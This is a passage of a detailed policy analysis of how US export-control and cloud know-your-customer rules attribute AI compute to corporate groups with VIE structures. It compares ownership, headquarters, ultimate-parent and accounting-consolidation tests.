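A regulator could try to fix an ownership test by counting the right to buy shares as ownership. For disclosure purposes, US securities law already treats an investor who can acquire shares within 60 days as their beneficial owner. The WFOE has an option on all of the operating company's shares, so its stake would rise from 0 to 100 percent, and the example group would count as one customer with 14 million TPP.

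The fix works on the example but is hard to draft. The rule would have to count the option even while foreign-ownership limits stop the WFOE from taking the shares itself, and it would have to cover variants like Alibaba's.

Counting options as ownership would also link companies that should be separate. If a large company paid for the right to buy an AI start-up in three years, the two would be treated as one customer from the day they signed, even though the start-up's founders still decided how much compute to rent. And options are usually private, so a provider could no longer work from ownership records alone.

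Pledges are easier to find because they are on a public register, but ordinary lenders take them too. If a pledge counted as ownership, a bank that accepted the founders' shares in two rival AI developers as collateral for loans would count as the owner of both, and the two developers' compute would be combined.

Another possible fix is to link companies that have the same individual owner. Tracing the Malaysian subsidiary's ownership already leads to a founder who owns 60 percent of the operating company. If that founder also owned half of the Cayman parent, a common-owner rule would put both subsidiaries in one group. This could work for a young private company whose founder has not yet sold much of it.

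A share-ownership test works less well for the large groups that use the most compute, because their founders have sold shares or been diluted as new ones were issued. Tencent's co-founder Ma Huateng is the registered owner of a little over half of Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, one of the group's main operating companies, but owns less than a tenth of Tencent itself. Some nominee shareholders are ordinary employees or managers with no large stake in the parent. A founder with a small stake can control a listed parent through super-voting shares, but a test that measures equity would also miss that control.

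The common-owner rule could also group the wrong companies. If a nominee owned a separate private business, the rule would link that business to the operating company, even though the listed group had no interest in it. The nominee may also have little say over the operating company's servers.

The third repair is to lower the threshold. This would fix Davis Polk's example, because any threshold of 49 percent or below brings in B, and then C. It would not link the group to the operating company, in which the group holds no shares. An ownership test links two companies when the stake is at least as large as the threshold, so a stake of zero fails at any threshold above zero, whether 25 percent, 10 percent or a single share. A threshold of zero would link every company in the world to every other.

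A lower threshold could help a common-owner rule. At 25 percent, for example, a founder with 60 percent of the operating company and 25 percent of the parent would connect the two. For Ma and Tencent, the threshold would have to be below 10 percent. But a lower threshold also allows more shareholders to count as owners. Up to 1/*t* separate shareholders can each reach a threshold of *t*, which is two at 50 percent, four at 25 percent and ten at 10 percent. With that many possible owners, the rule would start to link competitors that share an investor.

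A 10 percent share-ownership test could badly misattribute compute. Alibaba is a substantial shareholder in MiniMax under Hong Kong's listing rules, which means it holds at least 10 percent. The test would add MiniMax's compute to Alibaba's but treat Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. as unrelated to Alibaba, because the group owns no shares in it.

### Why regulators keep an ownership line

In December 2024, the US Justice Department issued a rule that limits the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to "covered persons" connected with China and certain other countries. Its test for subsidiaries follows OFAC's 50 percent rule. One commenter objected that an owner with 49 percent presents the same risk as one with 50. The department replied in *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* that a large minority stake did not necessarily carry as much risk as a majority.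 It also cited the need for "an objective, brightline rule" and companies' experience with the 50 percent line in other national security rules.

The department agreed that control without majority ownership could be dangerous, so it made control a ground for designating a company by name. BIS similarly applies an automatic rule to ownership and judges control case by case.

The Justice Department needed an automatic control test less than a compute regulator would. Its data rule also covers any foreign company organised under Chinese law, so it would reach the operating company directly, and the Malaysian subsidiary through ordinary share ownership, whether or not either belongs to the same group as the Cayman parent. To apply a compute threshold, the provider needs to know whether they belong to that group.

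The best argument for an ownership line is that two cloud providers with the same shareholder records will group customers in the same way. With a control test, one provider might think that a service agreement and two common directors are enough to show control, while the other might not, and they would then calculate different compute totals for the same group. A clear line also lets customers work out their own position before they place an order.

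This matters more under strict liability, where a company can break a rule without knowing it. BIS applies strict liability to the Affiliates Rule, although it considers knowledge when setting penalties. An exporter might check a buyer carefully and still be unable to discover a private contract between the buyer and a listed company. It seems unfair to punish the exporter for that, and the threat of punishment would probably make exporters refuse many harmless customers. This argument for a bright-line test is weaker for the Justice Department's rule, which has a "knowingly" standard.

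Shareholdings can be hard to find too. A commenter told the Justice Department that China's internet regulator had ordered providers of company databases to cut off users outside China. Another said that determining who owned companies in countries like China was often nearly impossible. The department dismissed the second comment as "entirely conclusory", because companies already have to trace ownership to comply with OFAC sanctions. Gibson Dunn, however, expects even exporters that pay for the best screening tools to face obstacles.

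Better data would make ownership tests more reliable for most companies, but even a complete and accurate share register wouldn't connect a variable interest entity to the group that controls it through contracts.

The arguments for a bright line support linking two companies automatically when one owns most of the other. They are less convincing as reasons to treat companies as separate whenever there is no majority owner, because a group could then use a standard set of contracts to stay below the threshold. A regulator could keep the automatic link for majority ownership and add a narrower test for control. Customers with no ownership link would lose some certainty, and how much would depend on how clearly the regulator defined control.

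### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a test for cloud customers that includes control as well as ownership. The draft rule would require US providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. It defines a beneficial owner as an individual who either "exercises substantial control over a Customer" or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance*. The National Law Review compares the proposal with the anti-money-laundering checks required of US banks.

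Under the ownership half of the definition, both founders would be beneficial owners of the Malaysian subsidiary, since each owns more than a quarter of the operating company above it. The Singapore subsidiary might have no beneficial owner under this half, if no investor held a quarter of the Cayman parent. The control half could link the two subsidiaries through the executive who runs the group, who might qualify as a beneficial owner of both, through shares in one case and contracts in the other. The WFOE itself would not qualify, because a beneficial owner must be an individual. A definition based on people could also cover a case like Alipay's after its control contracts ended.

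The provider would still have to compare the names in its customer files and add up the compute of the customers that matched. Identifying who controls a customer would also depend largely on what the customer disclosed. A Malaysian subsidiary that named only the two founders would be correct about its shareholders, and the provider might see no reason to ask for more. And the proposal covers only US providers, so a group could avoid it by renting from a foreign one.

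The proposal has not become law. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still lists it as proposed. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis. But Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) notes that the draft also implements a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, so the Commerce Department could still finish it without a new order on AI.

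## Headquarters and ultimate-parent tests in US chip rules

The Commerce Department never finished its rule on cloud customers, but BIS already applies another test to AI chips, based on where companies have their headquarters. An exporter generally needs a licence if the customer, or its *ultimate parent* (the company at the top of a chain of companies), has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China for export purposes.

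This test assigns each customer to a country, so it doesn't always require deciding which customers belong to the same group. But it still requires identifying the ultimate parent, and a VIE structure has two possible ultimate parents, one through share ownership and one through contracts.

### From companies that buy chips to companies that rent them

The test dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The first US controls on AI chips, a year earlier, had applied mainly to exports to China itself, so a Chinese company could order through a subsidiary in another country. The 2023 rule made the buyer's headquarters matter as well as the destination.

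In May 2025 BIS advised exporters on how to recognise orders for chips that might end up in China. For a new customer, it recommended examining the ownership structure to check whether the parent company was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The advice created no new licence requirement, but an exporter who ignores a warning sign will find it hard to claim later that it did not know. In a separate statement, BIS warned that chips for a foreign cloud provider could need a licence if the exporter knew that the provider would train AI models for companies headquartered in those places, and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese customer.

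BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, also applied the test to remote users. The rule made it possible to sell certain chips to China, under conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS a list of the intended remote users of rented infrastructure who are in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them. A company that never owned a chip could therefore be listed because of where its parent is located.

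By then, exporters had reason to doubt whether the original requirement was still in force. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations in January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so an exporter could argue that the headquarters test no longer applied.

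BIS rejected that argument on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement applies "even if the entities themselves are located outside" the listed countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the requirement is older than the Diffusion framework, so the promise not to enforce that framework did not suspend it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that servers containing the chips need a licence too.

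The test therefore applies to purchases of any size. Unless a licence exception applies, a Malaysian subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence to buy even one advanced chip, though until November 2026 it could rent thousands of the same chips from a nearby data center.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

That gap existed because BIS did not consider supplying computing power through the cloud to be an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS reached this conclusion in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014. When it announced the new rule, BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent customers from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

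The rule leaves most of the old position in place. It attaches the licence requirement to the chips in the data center, and the trigger is what the data center will do with them. Under the terms that BIS published, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if three conditions hold:

1. The party has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center, in any country, that will give direct or indirect access to computing power.
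2. The access is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
3. The volume is significant, which means more than 12 million TPP.

In US export law, knowledge of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and a regulator can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids finding out. A server manufacturer that ships to a Malaysian data center therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the tenants are. BIS also expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including whether persons in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control them. But a supplier that investigates properly and still misses a private contract has a defence that it would lack under the strict liability of the suspended Affiliates Rule.

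The threshold equals roughly 330 B200s, and ByteDance's subsidiary rented about six times as many in Norway. Only the compute that covered customers can use appears to count toward the threshold, so a very large data center with a few small Chinese tenants could stay below it.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could divide one large cluster among several buildings and count each one separately. The provision seems less suited to a customer that rents from unconnected operators. A Chinese company that took 7 million TPP at each of ten unrelated data centers would have 70 million in total, close to ByteDance's Norwegian order, but no site would exceed the threshold. If the company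 then connected the sites to train one model, a regulator might consider them linked, but each operator would know only about its own site.

The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a data center imports 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later offers half of them, or about 15.8 million TPP, to a company headquartered in Beijing. BIS says whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a licence, even though the chips stay in the same racks. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Putting covered US chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content doesn't apply.

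The rule took effect when it appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. Data centers that were already providing a significant volume of compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Services that start after publication get no grace period. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments open to challenge. The rule is an *interim final rule*, meaning that BIS is enforcing it while accepting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

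BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to VIE groups, since several of the largest run shops or video apps. But it requires a provider to know what the customer runs as well as who the customer is, because a customer can switch the same servers from ranking videos to training a language model.

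BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. Both overseas subsidiaries in the example group would therefore need licences to have chips delivered in their own countries, whichever company counted as their ultimate parent. A US cloud company could still bring chips into Malaysia under the exemption, but it would need a licence if it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to covered companies. For the example group, the identity of the ultimate parent now matters most when the group rents chips rather than buys them.

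### Adding up customers

The wording leaves some room to read the 12 million TPP limit as applying either to the compute a data center provides to all covered customers together or to the compute it provides to each one. BIS's summary of the rule refers to data centers that supply significant compute "to companies" headquartered in the covered countries, while its longer explanation has the phrase "to or for an entity". Wiley also uses the singular, describing the threshold as applying to compute provided to "an entity".

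Morrison Foerster uses the plural and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if covered customers count together. The rule's reference to "aggregate" TPP is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems, because TPP is measured per chip and any order of more than one chip has to be added up.

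A single total for all covered customers also fits the purpose better. With a separate limit for each, one data center could rent 10 million TPP to each of 20 Chinese companies and supply 200 million without a licence. The single total therefore seems the more likely meaning, but an operator with many small Chinese customers has some basis for arguing otherwise. Morrison Foerster lists how computing power is added up among the main points companies should consider commenting on.

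The answer determines how much the grouping of customers matters. Suppose a data center rents 7 million TPP to the example group's Malaysian subsidiary and 6 million to an unrelated company headquartered in Beijing, and both customers are covered. On the first reading, the total is 13 million and the operator needs a licence, whether or not the customers are related. On the second reading, each customer is below the limit, so the operator needs no licence.

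If the limit applied to each customer, a Beijing company could also try to avoid it by splitting an order between two subsidiaries, and the result would depend on whether "an entity" meant one company or a whole group. Splitting the order doesn't help at one data center under a single total, because both halves count toward it.

Even the single total depends on assigning each customer to the right country. If the Malaysian subsidiary were not covered, the total in the example would fall from 13 million to 6 million, and the licence requirement would no longer apply. For a VIE structure, assigning the country is the harder problem because it depends on what BIS means by an ultimate parent.

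### The undefined terms

BIS does not appear to have defined "headquartered" or "ultimate parent" for these rules, either by share ownership or by control. Its summary of the November rule uses both terms without explaining them. BIS could define them in the FAQs it publishes alongside the rule.

"Headquartered" could refer to the place where a company is registered, the address it gives as its head office, or the place where its senior managers work. A test based on registration would make little sense here, because the listed parents of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all Cayman companies, and the test would treat these Chinese groups as headquartered in the Cayman Islands.

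Cases where a company's official address differs from its real head office are harder to handle. PDD, the company behind the shopping apps Pinduoduo and Temu, uses a VIE structure. In 2023 it began listing a Dublin address for its principal executive offices, although most of its staff and business remained in China. PDD is headquartered in Ireland if the official address decides, but a regulator who looks at where the people who run it are based could conclude that it is headquartered in China.

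US courts have faced a similar problem in deciding which state a company belongs to. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. This is normally the headquarters, but not if the headquarters is just an office where the board meets. The decision interpreted a different law and doesn't bind BIS, but it would be a sensible model, since otherwise a group could change its treatment under the chip rules by renting an office.

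The evidence on whether "ultimate parent" refers to share ownership is mixed. BIS advised exporters in May 2025 to examine a customer's *ownership* structure, which suggests that it does. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives a similar interpretation of a related licence exception, describing eligible chip users as companies not headquartered in, "or owned by an entity headquartered in", a restricted country.

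BIS has written explicit tests for both majority ownership and control. A companion rule on chipmaking equipment from October 2023 exempts certain companies that are "not majority-owned" by one headquartered in China. BIS could have used those words again if it had wanted majority ownership to determine the ultimate parent. According to PolicyRisk, the January 2026 rule requires that independent testing laboratories not be "controlled by" companies headquartered in the covered countries, but identifies remote users by their ultimate parent. This contrast makes it hard to argue that "ultimate parent" must mean the controller, though it doesn't prove that it means something else.

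The November rule comes closest to combining ownership and control, because it requires data centers and exporters to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control". But that phrase doesn't specify which company to treat as the ultimate parent if ownership leads to one company and control to another.

Most exporters will probably look first at share ownership to identify a parent, since their screening software traces it. A lawyer for a VIE group could reasonably argue that the parent is the company in charge, as shown by the group's contracts and public accounts.

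### The test applied to the example group

The following analysis is an inference from the wording of the rules, and BIS has not endorsed it. The table assumes that a company has its headquarters where its managers work, and that the two overseas subsidiaries have their own managers, in Singapore and Malaysia.

| Company renting the compute | Top company by shares | Top company by control | Covered? |
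|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary | Cayman parent, run from Singapore | Cayman parent, run from Singapore | No |
| Malaysian subsidiary | Chinese operating company | Cayman parent, run from Singapore | By shares, yes; by control, no |
| Chinese operating company | Itself | Cayman parent, run from Singapore | Yes, because of its own headquarters |
| WFOE | Cayman parent, run from Singapore | Cayman parent, run from Singapore | Yes, because of its own headquarters |

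The VIE structure makes no difference in the last two rows. A company headquartered in China is covered regardless of its parent, so if the operating company or the WFOE rented servers abroad in its own name, nobody would need to examine the contracts. The same would be true of an overseas subsidiary that existed only on paper and was run entirely from an office in Hangzhou, at least if "headquartered" refers to the place of management.

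Whether the Malaysian subsidiary is covered depends on whether its ultimate parent is identified by share ownership or by control. Share ownership leads up to the operating company in China. That company's shareholders are two founders, who can't be a parent company because they are people, so the operating company is the ultimate parent and the subsidiary is covered. If the test is control, the chain continues through the contracts to the WFOE and then to the Cayman parent. That parent is run from Singapore, so the subsidiary may not be covered.

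The break in the share chain let part of the group avoid the Affiliates Rule's restrictions, but under the ultimate-parent test it leaves a Chinese company at the top of the Malaysian branch. This is usually the case in a VIE structure because the nominees are normally Chinese. Alibaba's newer arrangement adds companies and partnerships to the share chain, but the chain still ends in China.

A group could therefore lose this exposure by replacing its contracts with shares. If China lifted its ownership limits and the WFOE bought the operating company outright, even a test based purely on shares would trace the Malaysian subsidiary to the Cayman parent. The subsidiary's day-to-day management, servers and users could stay the same. This is because the test depends on the "ultimate" parent, so a Chinese company in the middle of the chain does not count. The subsidiary could still be covered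 if its servers worked "for" the operating company, since the rule includes compute provided for a company headquartered in China.

The Singapore subsidiary may fall outside the rules whether its ultimate parent is identified by share ownership or by control, because both lead to the same parent. A different definition of headquarters could bring it within the rules, if a regulator decided that the group's real centre was in China even though its managers have a Singapore address.

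The most important fact in the example is therefore where the Cayman parent's managers work. If they worked in Beijing, the parent would be headquartered in China, and both subsidiaries would be covered whether the test looks at shares or control. A data center that served both would then have 14 million TPP counted, and its operator would need a licence if covered customers are counted together. Most large VIE groups resemble this case. Tencent, for example, has its head office in Shenzhen, and Baidu has its in Beijing. For such groups, the ultimate-parent test works about as well as it would if they held everything through shares.

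With the managers in Singapore, only the Malaysian subsidiary's 7 million TPP can count, so the example group alone doesn't trigger the November rule on either reading. If the subsidiary instead rented 13 million TPP from one data center, the operator would need a licence under a share-ownership test, but perhaps not under a control test.

### Why control should be an additional test

Replacing share ownership with control throughout the rules would fix the grouping of customers with VIE structures, because it would connect the operating company to its Cayman parent. But in a headquarters test, it could also shift the attribution of compute away from China. Once a Chinese group moved its parent's management to Singapore, every foreign subsidiary of its operating company could claim a Singaporean ultimate parent.

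A control test is still needed for the opposite case. Suppose a Malaysian citizen owns all the shares of a Malaysian company that has signed a full set of VIE contracts with a group headquartered in Shenzhen. Share ownership leads only to the citizen, so the company would be its own ultimate parent and would not be covered. Under a control test, the contracts would lead to the Shenzhen group. Such contracts are not inherently limited to companies inside China.

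Since each test misses companies that the other finds, a rule could treat a customer as Chinese if any of these has its headquarters in China:

- the customer itself
- the company at the top of its share-ownership chain
- the company at the top of its control chain

This rule would cover both Malaysian companies. It would still not cover the Singapore subsidiary, because none of the three leads to China. The rule would also have to count any intermediate parent to close the loophole that opens when the WFOE buys the operating company. That would make the test much wider. For example, a US manufacturer's Malaysian factory would become a covered customer if the manufacturer held it through a Chinese subsidiary.

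The three-part rule would also catch some companies with only a weak connection to China. The example group's Malaysian subsidiary might serve only Malaysian users and take all its instructions from Singapore, but it would be covered because the Chinese operating company held its shares, while an identical subsidiary under the Cayman parent would not be. This distinction is hard to defend as a measure of who uses the compute, but the burden is moderate because the November rule requires a licence and doesn't ban the service. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the subsidiary could explain who directs it and what its servers do. If the rule didn't cover the subsidiary, BIS would have no application to review.

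## The accounting test: power and economic exposure

A regulator who wanted a control test for compute could borrow one that accountants have applied to VIE structures for two decades. A listed company must report the revenue, assets and debts of its whole group as if the group were one business. This is called *consolidation*. Under both US and international accounting standards, whether a company is consolidated depends on who has power over it and who gains or loses from its results, so a group can include companies that have no shareholders in common.

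### Why US accounting stopped relying on votes

For more than 40 years, US companies mainly consolidated the companies in which they held most of the votes. Deloitte's guide to the consolidation rules traces this approach to a 1959 accounting bulletin. It works well when the owners who vote also bear the risk. But a company that wanted to keep a debt out of its accounts could borrow through a separate entity and leave the votes with somebody else, or write the entity's founding documents so that there was little to vote on. Many of these *special-purpose entities* had ordinary uses, such as holding leases or bundles of loans.

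Under US practice, a company could generally leave such an entity out of its accounts if outside investors supplied at least 3 percent of the entity's capital. Enron, which collapsed in 2001, did not meet even this requirement with Chewco, a partnership formed in 1997. A committee of Enron's board found in 2002 that Chewco had raised about $11 million from outsiders, roughly the required share. But $6.6 million in cash from another Enron partnership secured the loans behind that money, so much of it was not at risk. *FASB tightens rules on special purpose entities* recounts that Enron had to take large debts back onto its books and report a loss that led to its bankruptcy.

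The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) responded in January 2003 with Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), which created the VIE category and raised the 3 percent figure to 10 percent, as a presumption that companies could rebut. By Deloitte's account, FASB had issued eight staff interpretations and a revised version by the end of the year, and the new category covered many ordinary operating businesses as well as the abusive entities it was meant for. Because the category is so broad, it can include a Chinese operating company with its own staff and customers.

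FIN 46 replaced votes with a calculation of who bore the risk. For each possible outcome *x*, with probability *p*, a company compared the result with the average outcome *μ*:

expected losses = sum of *p* × (*μ* − *x*), over all outcomes below the average

Suppose an entity has an even chance of producing $80 million or $120 million. The average is $100 million, so the expected losses are 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million, even though the entity never loses money in the everyday sense. A company that guaranteed 60 percent of any shortfall would absorb $6 million of that and would have to consolidate the entity, even if it had no say in running it and another company would receive most of the gains.

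FASB had doubted that anyone would accept most of an entity's risk without also controlling it. But Deloitte notes that companies with no power over an entity often ended up consolidating it. The calculation was also complex and depended on subjective estimates. After the financial crisis, FASB changed the test in June 2009, and *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) added the change to Topic 810 of its codified rules, usually cited as ASC 810. A company now consolidates a VIE only if it has both power over it and a potentially significant economic stake in it. The guarantor in the example would no longer consolidate the entity, but whoever ran it would if they also had enough to gain or lose.

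### The US test, applied to the example group

EY (2024) sets out the test in five steps, and the first two deal with exemptions. One exemption covers many ordinary businesses, but a company can't use it for an entity that it helped to design, that works almost entirely on its behalf, or that depends on it for more than half of its financial support. The example group designed its operating company's contracts, so it has to continue with the test. The analysis below assumes that the group has the full set of contracts that Alibaba uses.

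**Does the group have a variable interest?** A variable interest is a stake whose value rises and falls with the entity's results. Shares are the usual example, but a guarantee or a subordinated loan can also qualify. A service provider that charges a normal market fee and has no other significant stake usually doesn't have a variable interest. The WFOE does, because its fee is nearly all of the operating company's profits.

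**Is the operating company a VIE?** One of three conditions is enough:

- The owners have too little of their own capital at risk for the entity to finance its activities without further support.
- The owners as a group lack the power to direct its most important activities, don't bear its expected losses, or have no right to its remaining profits.
- Some owners' votes are out of proportion to their economic stakes, and nearly all of the entity's activities are for an investor with disproportionately few votes.

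The operating company meets the condition on capital if the WFOE lent the founders the money for their shares. ASC 810 excludes capital financed by another party involved with the entity, so the founders have no capital at risk, whatever amount appears in the company register. This exclusion closes the loophole that Enron used with Chewco. The operating company also meets the condition on owners' rights, because the founders have signed away their votes and profits.

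To determine who has power, the group has to identify the activities that "most significantly impact" the operating company's economic performance and who directs them. For a company that runs an app, these would probably include setting prices, signing large contracts and approving budgets. The WFOE can direct all of these because it can choose the board, and this counts as power even if the WFOE never uses it. A bank's right to veto the sale of major assets would not take that power away, because ASC 810 treats the veto as a protection for the lender.

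Even if the founders manage the company from day to day, they are probably "de facto agents" under ASC 810. This category includes a company's own officers and employees, people who received their stakes through a loan from it, and, in most cases, people who can't sell their stakes without its approval. The founders probably fit all three descriptions. Deloitte explains that FASB added the category to stop companies from avoiding consolidation through related parties. Under the decision tree in BDO's *Control and Consolidation Under ASC 810*, accountants can also examine such parties as a group if no single party has both power and economic exposure.

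To meet the economic exposure test, a company must bear losses or gains that could be significant to the VIE. There is no fixed percentage, and the WFOE's fee easily qualifies.

The party with both power and exposure is the *primary beneficiary* and must consolidate the VIE. Alibaba consolidates Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. in its annual report because the contracts give the group both the power and the profits.

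In the example, the Cayman parent consolidates the operating company through the WFOE. It also consolidates the Malaysian subsidiary, which the operating company owns outright, and the Singapore subsidiary, which the parent owns directly. Both renters therefore belong to one group with 14 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold for due diligence.

### The international test

The international standards that Tencent uses have no separate test for VIEs. The relevant standard is IFRS 10, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in 2011. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls another company if it has all of the following:

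- *Power*, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns.
- *Variable returns*, meaning exposure or rights to returns that depend on how the company performs.
- *A link between them*, meaning the ability to use its power to affect its own returns.

The requirement for a link between power and returns separates a company that acts for itself from an agent that acts for others. A fund manager who chooses every investment is still using that power for the investor if the manager earns a small market-rate fee and a single investor can dismiss the manager at will. The example group's WFOE acts for itself. It has power because it chooses the operating company's directors, and it has variable returns because its fee depends on profits. Those directors' decisions change the size of the fee, which links the WFOE's power to its returns. The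 Cayman parent would therefore consolidate the operating company under IFRS 10 too, and the group's total would again be 14 million TPP.

The two systems can differ over an investor with a large minority stake. The guidance in IFRS 10 gives the example of an investor with 48 percent of the votes in a company with thousands of other shareholders, none holding more than 1 percent. If the others have no arrangement to act together, the investor has power. The others can outvote an investor with a share *s* of the votes only if more than *s*/(1 − *s*) of their votes are cast against it. For a 48 percent stake, that is 48/52, or about 92 percent.

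In a second example in the guidance, one investor holds 35 percent of the votes, three others hold 5 percent each, and scattered shareholders hold the rest. Holders of 75 percent of the votes have taken part in recent meetings, so the other shareholders there held 40 percent and can outvote the investor if they agree. The investor therefore doesn't have power, even if enough of them have voted with it in the past to give it a majority.

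US standards have no equivalent rule for ordinary companies, so an investor with 48 percent normally doesn't consolidate. The results for the main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | US standards | IFRS 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the votes, with no unusual rights for others | Consolidate | Consolidate |
| Operating company under a full set of control contracts | Consolidate, as a VIE | Consolidate |
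| 48 percent of the votes, with the rest widely scattered | Normally don't consolidate | Consolidate |
| Joint venture in which both partners must agree on every major decision | Neither partner consolidates | Neither partner consolidates |

If a group and a 48 percent affiliate of this kind each rented 7 million TPP, they would count as one customer with 14 million under IFRS 10, but normally as two customers with 7 million each under US standards. To treat groups equally, a regulator would have to choose one standard for all customers, and some groups would then need a second analysis just for their compute.

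### Consolidation as an attribution test

An attribution rule could treat two customers as one whenever the same consolidated accounts include both. The rule would have to use the accounts of the highest company that prepares them, because a lower company's accounts can omit part of the group. If the example group's operating company published its own accounts, they would include the Malaysian subsidiary but not the Singapore one.

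The main advantage of the accounting test is that companies have already applied it. Managers decide which companies to consolidate, outside auditors check the decision, and securities regulators can challenge it. A cloud provider could use the result instead of interpreting contracts written in Chinese. Listed groups also name their principal consolidated VIEs, so two providers that read the same annual report would usually link the same companies. This gives a control test some of the consistency of a fixed ownership threshold.

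The rule would also fit the incentives of most groups that use VIE structures, because they want their operating companies' revenue in the group's accounts. A group that denied controlling such a company to stay below a compute threshold would also have to remove the company's sales from its accounts. But a group might be glad to leave out an affiliate that only rents servers, because the affiliate has costs and little revenue.

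Consolidation is also better than a low ownership threshold at keeping separate companies' compute separate. Uniqus' *Accounting Standards Codification 810* (2024) explains that an investor with significant influence over a company, but not control, records its share of the company's profit and doesn't consolidate the company. The consolidation rule would therefore keep MiniMax's compute separate from Alibaba's, while a 10 percent ownership test would combine them because of Alibaba's stake in MiniMax. Because a VIE has at most one primary beneficiary, the rule also wouldn't attribute the same servers to several unrelated investors.

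### What the accounts leave out

Many AI developers are private and publish no accounts, and some private companies don't have to apply the VIE test. According to Deloitte, since 2018 FASB has offered an exemption for entities under common control if the reporting company, the entity and their common parent are all private and meet certain other criteria. A group that used the exemption would count votes instead, which would treat an operating company as separate from its controller.

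The OECD's 2015 model rules for country-by-country tax reporting address a similar problem by defining a group to include companies that would have to consolidate if their shares traded on a public exchange. A compute rule could use the same wording, but the private group would then have to do the analysis itself, and the provider would have no audited answer to rely on.

The company that rents the servers may not appear by name even in a listed group's accounts, because groups list their principal subsidiaries, and which ones count as principal depends on the group's size. Renting 7 million TPP costs about $11 million a year, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of Alibaba's revenue. A subsidiary renting that much could easily go unnamed, though it would account for more than half of the 12 million threshold. It would normally still be in the consolidated figures, so the group could confirm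 the link if a provider asked. The OECD rules also cover companies that a group has left out of its accounts only because they are small.

A group also has to keep its conclusion under review, and that conclusion may change as soon as someone amends the contracts. Outsiders usually learn of the change later. Foreign companies listed in the United States have four months after the end of their financial year to file an annual report, so a change on the first day of one year might not appear in one for 16 months. A developer could rent and release a large amount of compute in that time.

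The standards also change. The 2009 reform moved some entities out of one company's accounts even though nobody's actual control had changed. In January 2025, FASB asked whether a single consolidation model should replace the current two, one for VIEs and one for companies controlled by votes. A compute rule that referred to ASC 810 would therefore have to specify whether later amendments applied automatically.

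Some companies are also not consolidated by anyone. In projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*, a 2004 interview, a Deloitte accountant said that this was common and would remain so under FIN 46. The current rules still allow it when unrelated parties share power. If two AI developers put their servers in a joint venture and required both partners' consent for every major decision, the venture's compute would be attributed to neither of them.

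Control by an individual is another gap, because individuals don't publish consolidated accounts. If a founder personally controls two companies that have no contracts with each other, neither company has to consolidate the other merely because they have the same owner. This applies to Alibaba and Alipay after their control contracts ended, and to MiniMax and its founder's two licence companies. US rules often refer to businesses under "common control", but FASB has never defined the term in its glossary. Bloomberg Tax's *US Accounting Board to Tackle Thorny ‘Common Control’ Definition* (2026) reports that FASB began a project to define it in January. A definition could help a regulator write a rule for such pairs, even if their accounts remained separate.

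### Economic performance and control of computing

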